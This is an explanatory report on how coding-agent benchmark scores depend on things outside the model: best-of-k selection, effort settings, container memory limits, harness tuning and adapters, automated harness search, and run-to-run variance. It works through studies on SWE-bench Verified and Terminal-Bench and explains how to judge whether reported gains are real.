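Some evaluators also report the chance that every attempt succeeds, which matters to anyone who needs a reliable tool. Snorkel AI (2026) reports how many tasks in its Senior SWE-Bench a model solves on a single trial, on at least one of three trials, and on all three. A large gap between the last two figures means the model's results depend heavily on luck.

Averaging the score over five trials gives a steadier estimate of pass@1, because results vary between identical runs, but it doesn't raise the expected score.

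### Choosing one answer to submit

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug needs one patch and has no hidden tests to show which attempt works. In best-of-k selection, a system produces k candidates and submits the one it judges best. Choosing at random gives the same score as pass@1 on average, while choosing a correct candidate whenever there is one gives the same score as pass@k.

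Real selectors can fall far short of perfect. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems. But when Chen and colleagues submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. This selector raised the score by fewer than 7 points, while a perfect one would have raised it by about 40.

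Systems now have better ways to choose among candidate solutions. In one, the model writes its own tests, runs every candidate against them and discards those that fail. This catches crashes and careless mistakes but rarely a misunderstood request, as with the bug-fixing agents that Lin and colleagues studied.

Another method is voting. The system runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and submits one from the largest group. Voting works when correct programs agree and wrong ones fail in different ways. With five attempts that each have a 40% chance of being correct, voting picks a correct program about 71% of the time if no two wrong programs agree and ties are broken at random. If all the wrong programs make the same mistake, it succeeds only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

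A system can also use a scoring model, a second model that reads each candidate and estimates how likely it is to be correct. This works even if the candidates can't be run. However, a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong patch that the scoring model overrates, so adding candidates may eventually stop helping.

A best-of-k score is a legitimate result for the whole system if the selector never sees the hidden tests. But it is a mistake to compare that score with another model's single-attempt score and credit the difference to the model.

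### Parallel attempts and effort settings in model launches

Anthropic's launch post for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, averaged over ten trials, and 82.0% in a "high compute" setup. In that setup, the model made several attempts at each task in parallel. Anthropic discarded any patch that broke the project's visible tests, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest, without using hidden tests.

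The 4.8-point gain means about a fifth fewer failures. The post doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't work out how much computing the gain took. Even for the 77.2% score, the model was instructed to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write tests before starting on the problem.

By 2026, launch results put more emphasis on effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons and works before it finishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores at maximum effort, averaged over five trials, unless it states otherwise. On CursorBench, a benchmark from the maker of the Cursor code editor, the model scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at its own maximum. Fable 5.1 therefore led by 0.8 points at medium effort and 6.2 points at maximum.

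More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode 1.1, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings it met more of the criteria for correct code, but it also made more small, unrequested changes, such as editing a documentation page. FrontierCode fails a patch that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* quotes a similar explanation from FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee, who observed that Opus 5 tends to rewrite surrounding code at high effort.

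Spending more on the newer Claude Fable 5.2 also stops helping beyond a certain point. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the model scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 at maximum effort than at "xhigh", the setting just below. It cost an average of $44.70 per task at maximum effort, compared with $6.72 at high effort.

Published comparisons sometimes run models at different effort settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at xhigh effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% at medium effort. Carbon's score might rise with more effort, or it might fall, as Fable 5.1's did on the earlier version of the benchmark, so the eight-point gap is an uncertain measure of the difference between the models.

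### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The computer an agent runs on also affects its score. In 2026 Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Its software guaranteed each container those amounts but shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a program that briefly needed extra memory could end the whole attempt. The official leaderboard used a provider that allowed short bursts above the recommendation.

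Anthropic then tested six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, while keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks fixed (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*). Between the strictest setting and no limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

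The fall in errors doesn't explain all of that rise. When Anthropic tripled the allowance, errors dropped from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between triple the allowance and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so more than half of this gain must have come from attempts that would not have ended in an infrastructure error. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run demanding test suites, which let them solve tasks in ways they couldn't before.

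The task `bn-fit-modify` shows how a memory limit can look like a lack of skill. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, which works when there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution, and the attempt scores zero.

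Other models code the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, so they pass under the tight limit and appear to be better at statistics. Working on a small machine is a fair skill to test, but it is different from statistical ability, and a single score doesn't separate the two.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the original memory. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the right threshold will differ between benchmarks.

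Terminal-Bench 4.0 has longer time limits and more memory and processing power for some tasks. Anthropic expects the choice of computing provider to affect scores much less on this version. It measured a score of 52.3% for Opus 5, close to the 51.8% on the public leaderboard.

### Do benchmarks give AI too little labour?

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a co-author argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many benchmarks understate what AI can do because the systems get too little labour. The examples so far might suggest instead that large budgets overstate it. Becker and his co-author consider labour adequate when a system can use tokens until its performance stops improving or, for comparisons of cost, until it has cost more than a human would.

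On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, agents spent at most a few dollars per run. The benchmark's creator estimates that a person would need a few hours for each task, which would cost hundreds of dollars in labour. On PaperBench, which involves reproducing published research, people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long and their score was the best of three attempts.

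The main evidence comes from METR's RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. The researchers expected scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, but scores kept rising. According to a footnote in the post, the score within a single attempt typically levels off over time. The continued gains came from making many attempts and keeping the best, which works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their score as they go.

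That condition limits how far the argument extends to coding benchmarks. An agent trying to make a program faster can time each version and keep the fastest, but an agent fixing a bug can't see the hidden tests that decide its grade, so the value of extra attempts depends on how well it chooses among them. The Verdent results suggest that even good selection may add little, because the model never solves some tasks however often it tries.

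In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's models stopped after two to four hours on average. A longer time limit wouldn't help these agents unless someone got them to keep working. Longer runs tended to score higher, which Becker and his co-author take as a sign that the agents could do better. They may be right, but the longer runs may have scored higher because they were already going well.

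Spending has also risen since those benchmarks appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on an index that covers more than coding. That is still much less than the cost of several hours of an expert's time, so the argument holds on cost for long tasks. But on FrontierCode 2.0 the model's score stopped rising before its most expensive setting, so a single attempt there already gets adequate labour by the first of Becker's two definitions.

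The argument is strongest for long projects that an agent can divide into parts or check while working. Becker and his co-author name large software projects and machine-learning experiments as likely examples, and say that METR doesn't yet know what the limits are. Newer benchmarks are starting to allow such work. On FrontierSWE v2, whose tasks include translating a large physics program from one programming language to another, the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on one task.

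## Tuning the harness to a particular benchmark

Developers can raise a benchmark score without changing the model by adjusting the harness to suit the tasks. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gained 13.7 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 this way while using the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, throughout.

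Readers can't tell from the final score alone whether a gain like this came from fixing a defect that would cause trouble on any task, from fitting the harness to one benchmark's rules, or from luck.

### The tuning loop

An engineer runs the benchmark, reads the failed attempts, changes a prompt, tool or limit, and runs the benchmark again. If the score goes up, the engineer keeps the change and moves on to the next failure.

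LangChain automated much of this work. After each run, several AI agents read the records of the attempts, and another agent turned their findings into suggestions, which a person could check. The score rose from 52.8%, with a default prompt and standard tools, to 66.5%, or about 12 more of the 89 tasks.

The most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain added instructions to test the work, and a step that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check the result against the task. In other attempts, the agent got stuck on a broken approach and tried ten or more small variations of it. The harness now counts the edits to each file and, after a certain number, suggests that the agent reconsider its approach.

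Most changes of this kind take little work. The table lists some common ones. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

| Change to the harness | Failure it removes |
|---|---|
| Shorten old tool output | Old test logs and file listings fill the context window |
| Accept an edit that misquotes the file slightly, for instance by a space | The harness rejects a correct change because the quoted text doesn't match |
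| Detect repeated actions | The agent tries the same failing command again and again |
| Remind the agent to test before it submits | The agent stops at its first plausible solution |
| Explain the task format, such as the need for exact file paths | The solution works, but the grader looks for it in a different place |
| Warn the agent when time is running out | The agent reaches the limit with nothing finished |

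How much each change helps depends on the benchmark. A reminder to test may not help much on SWE-bench, where commercial agents fixed almost as many bugs when they could not run the tests.

Part of LangChain's gain came from the effort setting. The agent scored only 53.9% with the highest effort throughout, because it kept running out of time, and 63.6% with effort one level lower. LangChain settled on the highest effort for planning and checking and the lower level for the work in between, which scored 66.5%. This tuning suits Terminal-Bench, which has strict time limits, but Trivedy points out that everyday programming usually has none.

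Trivedy gives no separate figures for most of the other changes, which is typical. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that engineers can tell from a single score for the whole system that something failed, but not which part to fix. To find out, they have to remove changes one at a time and rerun the benchmark. This is slow when one task can take hours, and many teams rely on intuition instead.

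### Shortening old output in a small context window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a package of such changes more carefully than most studies. It compared two versions of one harness, Yuj, using the same model, tasks and time limit.

In the basic version, the model sees the whole conversation at every step, including all earlier commands and their output. When the conversation fills the context window, the run ends, even if the patch is incomplete.

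The modified version starts shortening old tool output once the text fills half the context window. It keeps the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones. The length allowed for an older result halves each time the number of newer results doubles. This shortening needs no extra calls to the model. The modified version also detects repeated or stalled work and tells the model to try something else, and it corrects a few predictable mistakes in commands.

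On one task from the web framework Django, an early tool result was 26,684 characters long, and the model later received only 512 of them. In the same run, the agent repeated an earlier request without having edited any code, so the harness prompted it to change its approach.

The main comparison used 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a 20,480-token context window and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 tasks with the basic version and 72 with the modified one. The modified version solved 34 tasks that the basic one did not, and missed 5 that the basic one solved. Lewis then ran the same package with three other models, without changing it for them. The table shows complete solutions out of 169.

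| Model | Window (tokens) | Basic | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Devstral | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Nemotron's nine extra solutions could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the other models' gains in the small window are too large to be.

The lesson is limited because, with the 262,144-token window in the last row, fewer than 1% of runs filled the window, so the shortening had almost nothing to fix. The basic version also solved more tasks with the large window (102) than the modified version did with the small one (72). The pattern was the same on 316 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The package raised the number of complete solutions from 31 to 72 with a 49,152-token window, but with the large window the number was 101 without the package and 99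 with it. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, the package still helped with the large window, raising the average share of required tests passed from 24% to 31%, though each version completed only five tasks.

Context windows of normal size sometimes fill up. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B with a window of about 131,000 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which stops when the window is full. As a result, 11 of 45 attempts at the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks failed, but only 18 of 447 attempts at the other tasks failed for this reason. Claude Code and OpenCode already condense long conversations automatically, so Lewis's package would probably add less to them than it added to the basic version of Yuj.

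The modified version also took about twice as many model turns in the main comparison (6,517 against 3,280), because the basic version so often stopped early. The result is fair for the package as a whole, but it doesn't show that the model used computing resources more efficiently.

Lewis ran each version only once per task and chose the settings partly based on earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks. The results from the three additional models show that the package works for models it wasn't tuned on, but the models attempted the same 169 tasks, so the results don't show that it works on new ones.

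### OpenClaw with a minimal and a full adapter

Among changes outside the model, the software that connects a harness to a benchmark had the largest effect. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that people use for office work and web browsing as well as code. The benchmark has 350 tasks in the SWE-bench format, across eight programming languages. OpenClaw normally finishes a job with a written reply, but the SWE-bench grader only accepts a patch, so the researchers had to write an adapter between the two.

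OpenClaw running the model GLM 5.1 solved 67 tasks (19.1%) with a minimal adapter and 257 (73.4%) with the full adapter.

The minimal adapter sent OpenClaw the issue and prompted it to write the patch in its final reply. The patch has to state which lines it replaces and how many, and copy some surrounding code exactly. For example, the header `@@ -112,7 +112,8 @@` means that seven lines starting at line 112 become eight. If the model miscounts or misquotes a line, the grader may be unable to apply the patch, which happened with 69.1% of submissions. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and a program generated the patch from the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

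Rejected patches account for roughly 150 of the 190 missing solutions, if they would have solved tasks as often as the patches that could be applied. About 108 of the minimal adapter's patches could be applied, and 67 of them, or 62%, solved the task. At that rate, the total with no rejections would have been about 217. The estimate of 150 is probably somewhat high, because long patches for hard tasks offer more chances to miscount.

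The full adapter also prepared the workspace, gave fuller instructions and removed stray files from the patch. Zheng, Han and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these changes. They ran each version only once, but a 54-point gap is far too large to be noise.

The lower score, 19.1%, was the misleading one. A reader who saw only that score could have concluded that OpenClaw could hardly fix bugs, when its main problem was writing patches by hand.

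### Picking the best of ten equal versions

Most tuning gains are much smaller than that, and repeated tuning can raise the score slightly even when the agent hasn't improved. Suppose an engineer writes ten equally good versions of a prompt and runs each one once. The scores will differ because agents don't behave identically every time, and the engineer will keep the highest score, which probably came from the luckiest run.

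If a system has a chance *p* of solving each of *n* tasks, and every result is independent, the standard deviation of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When a harness is tested on 100 tasks with a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points. If ten equally good versions are tested and their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the version with that score appears 7.7 points better than it is. On 500 tasks with a 75% pass rate, the standard deviation is 1.94 points and the false gain is 3.0 points.

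The real figures are smaller because all ten versions attempt the same tasks. Every version solves the easiest tasks and fails the hardest, so these tasks add the same amount to every score. The scores differ only because of the tasks that a version might either solve or fail.

Evaluators can measure this by running the same system twice and counting the tasks whose result changes. If task *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of success, its result differs between two runs with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and its contribution to the variance of the score is proportional to *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). So if a share *f* of tasks changes between runs, the standard deviation of the score is

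√(*f*/(2*n*)).

When Liu and Han reran unchanged systems on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of the results changed. If results change at that rate, the false gain from picking the best of ten falls from 7.7 points to 3.9 on 100 tasks, and from 3.0 to 1.8 on 500.

Some systems are noisier than this. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran unchanged systems ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The ten scores spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the system. The standard deviations were above 1.5 points, so picking the best of ten runs produces a false gain of at least 2.3 points.

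Trying more versions of the harness inflates the best score further, but slowly. The best of 60 equally good versions scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

An engineer can remove most of this luck by running the winning version again several times. But tuning can also fit the harness to particular tasks. Suppose three tasks need the same obscure software package, and the engineer adds installation instructions to the prompt. The instructions would raise the score in every rerun, but they wouldn't help with tasks that don't need the package.

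A held-out set exposes both problems. Before tuning begins, the engineer sets aside some tasks that nobody will use to choose or design changes. After tuning, the engineer runs the original and final harnesses on the held-out tasks. Any luck the final version had on the tuning tasks doesn't carry over, and hints about those tasks don't help. The held-out set stops working as a check if engineers score every change on it and keep whatever raises the score, because they are then tuning to it as well.

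Held-out sets need to be fairly large. According to Liu and Han, a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

LangChain's 13.7-point gain is too large to be luck alone, but Trivedy reports no held-out result, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain on new tasks. In a later post, LangChain warns that agents that improve a harness tend to overfit to the tests they can see, and recommends held-out sets and human review.

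### Automated harness search

In automated harness search, an AI agent runs the whole tuning loop. It can try dozens of versions of the harness in a few hours, which makes held-out tasks even more important.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code read the code, scores and full records of all earlier versions of a harness and then write new ones. A typical search tested about 60 versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that was one of the search's two starting points. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, and the next best harness on the leaderboard scored 35.5%.

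The harness search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues disclose this, call it standard practice on Terminal-Bench, and argue that dividing such a small benchmark would have left too little to learn from. They read the new harnesses and searched them for text specific to particular tasks. This check would catch a hard-coded answer, but not a harness that scored well by chance. The lead over Terminus-KIRA is about one and a half tasks, and the leaderboard gives Terminus-KIRA's score a margin of 2.6 points either way, so the harness search may not have improved on it.

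The same method did generalise in mathematics. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness that looks up similar solved problems, using one small model to choose among versions. On 200 held-out problems, the chosen harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used in the search.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the missing held-out test for coding, using a different search method. They divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the new harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. The average across the three models stayed at 63.2%.

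They conclude that the search overfits. Their data show the lack of improvement more clearly than the overfitting, because even when the search and the test shared all 89 tasks, the average chance of solving a task in one attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. With only 34 tasks, run twice each, a true average gain of up to about 5 points could also have gone unnoticed if about 13% of results change between identical runs.

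Wang and colleagues also compared the search with simply using the same resources to run the original harness five times on each task. When the model had to choose one of its five attempts without access to the hidden tests, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Five rounds of harness search under the same conditions gave 67.4%. When both methods had access to the test results, at least one of the five ordinary attempts succeeded on 82.0% of the tasks, while the five rounds of search solved 79.0%. Some of the apparent gain from a better harness may therefore come from trying each task more than once.

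Other studies did find gains on held-out tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports these pass rates for three open models on tasks that it labels held-out:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% |

These samples are small too. The percentages are consistent with 21 held-out tasks on Terminal-Bench and 33 on SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts at each, so GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one extra success. But all six results went up, several by a lot, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

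How well the agents scored before tuning may explain much of the disagreement. The models in *Self-Harness* began with low scores, so more of their failures may have been ones that a better harness could prevent. The models Wang and colleagues tested already solved about two thirds of the tasks with only a command line. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which new prompts and tools do little to fix. In unfamiliar video games, where their agents had far more room to improve, letting an agent rewrite its own harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, also found that the gains depend strongly on the starting harness.

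On the same benchmark, a developer who reported the best score from a search would usually have overstated how well the final harness did on the test tasks. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness scored lower on those tasks than the search's best score on the validation tasks, which were used to compare versions. *HarnessOpt-Bench* cautions that in some cases the test tasks may simply have been harder.

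Held-out tasks are becoming more common in this research. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), whose benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, the agent that revises the harness never sees the test tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports a rise from 72.2% to 80.6% on Terminal-Bench. An intermediate version reached 83.3%, but the developers kept the version that did best on separate validation tasks.

### General repairs and benchmark-specific ones

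A general fix removes a failure that also happens in ordinary use, while a benchmark-specific fix helps only under that benchmark's rules or on its tasks. To tell them apart, an engineer can freeze the change, run the old and new harnesses several times each on tasks increasingly unlike those used for tuning, and compare the results.

| Where the gain still appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
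| Only in the run that led the engineer to keep the change | Luck |
| In reruns on the same tasks, but not on held-out ones | The change fits those particular tasks |
| On held-out tasks, but not on other benchmarks | The change fits the benchmark's format, limits or grader |
| On other benchmarks and on everyday work | General repair |

Few studies run the test in the last row. *MemoHarness* tried its Terminal-Bench harness on SWE-Bench Pro, which the search had not used, and the score rose by 5.9 points to 76.5%. That is encouraging, but the test seems to have had only about 17 tasks, so the gain may be just one more task solved.

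Trying the change with other models is a separate test. LangChain tuned its harness on GPT-5.2-Codex, and an earlier version of the harness scored 59.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. Trivedy says this was worse than with Codex because the team had not run the same tuning loop for Claude. A harness can also suit a model because the model was trained in it. A useful fix may stop mattering as models change. Trivedy expects this to happen to loop detection once models get stuck less often.

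A general repair can fail this test if the new tasks never trigger the problem it fixes. Lewis's package produced no more complete solutions when the context window was large, but shortening old output is a sensible repair for any agent that runs out of context. Engineers should measure how often the failure occurs as well as the score. In the OpenClaw case, the share of patches that couldn't be applied fell from 69.1% to under 1.5%, which is direct evidence that the adapter fixed the intended problem.

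Reading a change to the harness also helps show whether it was tuned to the benchmark. A more forgiving edit command would be useful to an agent in any codebase. A warning that time is short is useful mainly under a strict time limit. Advice on installing a package that only three tasks need was almost certainly added to raise the score.

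## How much scores move when only the harness changes

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that on SWE-bench Verified, harnesses "matter as much as models", and many developers still think so. In newer experiments that change only the harness, most differences between mature harnesses are under five percentage points, but a few pairings of model and harness show gaps of 14 to 29 points. A harness that does badly with one model may be the best choice for another.

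### The spreads behind the belief

Brand and Denain estimated that a good harness could raise performance by up to 20%, and gave three examples. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. GPT-4o's score rose from 23% with SWE-agent to 33.2% with Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's tests, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

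Differences other than the harness may contribute to these gaps. The two DeepSeek scores come from different evaluators, and some harnesses submit the best of several attempts, which takes a larger budget.

Leaderboards show even wider spreads. Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. As they say, the model can't explain the difference. But a programmer who switches from Claude Code to ForgeCode shouldn't expect to gain 22 points, because the entries come from different teams, which could choose their own settings and tune their harnesses on the benchmark's public tasks, as LangChain did.

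Liu and Han cite a 27.4-point spread across five harnesses running the same model, from the study in which OpenClaw's score depended heavily on its adapter. They point out that almost all published harness comparisons use a single run of each system, so nobody can tell how much a system's score would differ if it ran twice.

### How much an unchanged system varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They ran each of the twelve setups ten times, which gave the spreads of 2.2 to 6.0 points already mentioned and a median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

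Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at normal settings. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next token, so identical runs should give identical results. But servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks as most likely. After that, the runs continue from different text.

In one example at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. Two runs matched for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second run searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

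A difference between two harnesses therefore has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness before it means much. Suppose each harness attempts *n* tasks *r* times, and *f* is again the share of results that changes between runs. The smallest true difference that a comparison will usually detect is roughly

2.8 × √(*f*/(*nr*)).

"Usually" here means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. At the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 2-point difference on 500 tasks takes nine runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

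Luck matters far more on a single task, because there are no other tasks to average it out. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the predictions on flights the agents had never seen. The typical variation between runs of one pairing (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

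### Three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Every system had the same tasks, a 15-minute limit and nearly the same instructions.

| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
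|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.15 million and 1.55 million |

The largest gap in pass rates is 8 points, or four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. The other gaps are 2 points or zero. With one run on 50 tasks, the data fit anything from no effect to a fairly large one.

OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task it solves, but that figure is probably too high. Goose's totals, including everything it sent to the model, come to only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. Liu and Han measured a fixed overhead of nearly 1,400 tokens per call in mini-swe-agent, the lightest harness they tested, before any conversation had built up. Goose's counter may leave out text that the harness sends again at every turn, and Vats and Golev themselves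 list differences in token accounting as a possible contributor. The gap between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. About half of OpenHands-SDK's failures were either wrong solutions submitted as finished or attempts that used up their 40 turns. Goose and OpenCode never submitted a wrong solution as finished, according to Vats and Golev's classification. This difference matters to a programmer who has to check the agent's work, even if the pass rates are the same.

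Giving the harnesses nearly identical instructions makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes one of the usual differences between them. OpenCode had no turn limit, while the other two harnesses had one.

### Seven models in three production harnesses

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. They also reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, to compare the effect of switching harnesses with the normal variation between runs. They gave the agents no internet access because many had looked up the published fixes in earlier runs, which they discarded.

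All seven models attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had judged hardest. The table shows how many each one solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result of a separate run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 21 and 20 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
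| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 18 | 20 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 14 | 17 and 18 | 19 and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 10 |

Two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs have slightly fewer than 45 scored tasks because of infrastructure faults.

Each harness has the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-swe-agent tie for the highest with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the three harnesses are within 1.5 points of each other. A single run can easily mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-swe-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

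Four of the models also attempted the study's other 447 tasks, enough to estimate how large a difference between harnesses could be. A nonsignificant result can mean only that there were too few tasks to detect a difference, so Liu and Han calculated a 90% interval for each difference and checked whether all of it lay within 5 points of zero. It did in eight of the twelve comparisons. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

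These intervals are fairly narrow because Liu and Han compared the harnesses task by task. In a paired comparison, only the tasks that one harness solves and the other fails count. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three harnesses completed 391 of the tasks. Claude Code solved 11 that mini-swe-agent failed, and failed 3 that mini-swe-agent solved. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time, so Claude Code's 2-point lead could well be luck.

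For the same reason, the 45 hard tasks provide little evidence about which harness works better for any single model. Two runs disagree on about six of them. Even if all six favoured the same harness, that would happen by chance 3% of the time, which is only just below the usual 5% threshold.

Liu and Han also compared how many results changed after a harness swap with how many changed after a rerun. On the hard tasks, a harness swap and a rerun each changed a median of 13% of the results, while a model swap changed 26%. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a harness swap changed 7% to 8% and a rerun 6% to 8%.

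Two harnesses can have equal scores but different strengths, so Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably solved and another didn't. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 of those cases, and a different one each time in the other 7. The models also tended to edit the same files whichever harness they used. This is good evidence that most of the small differences between these harnesses come from chance.

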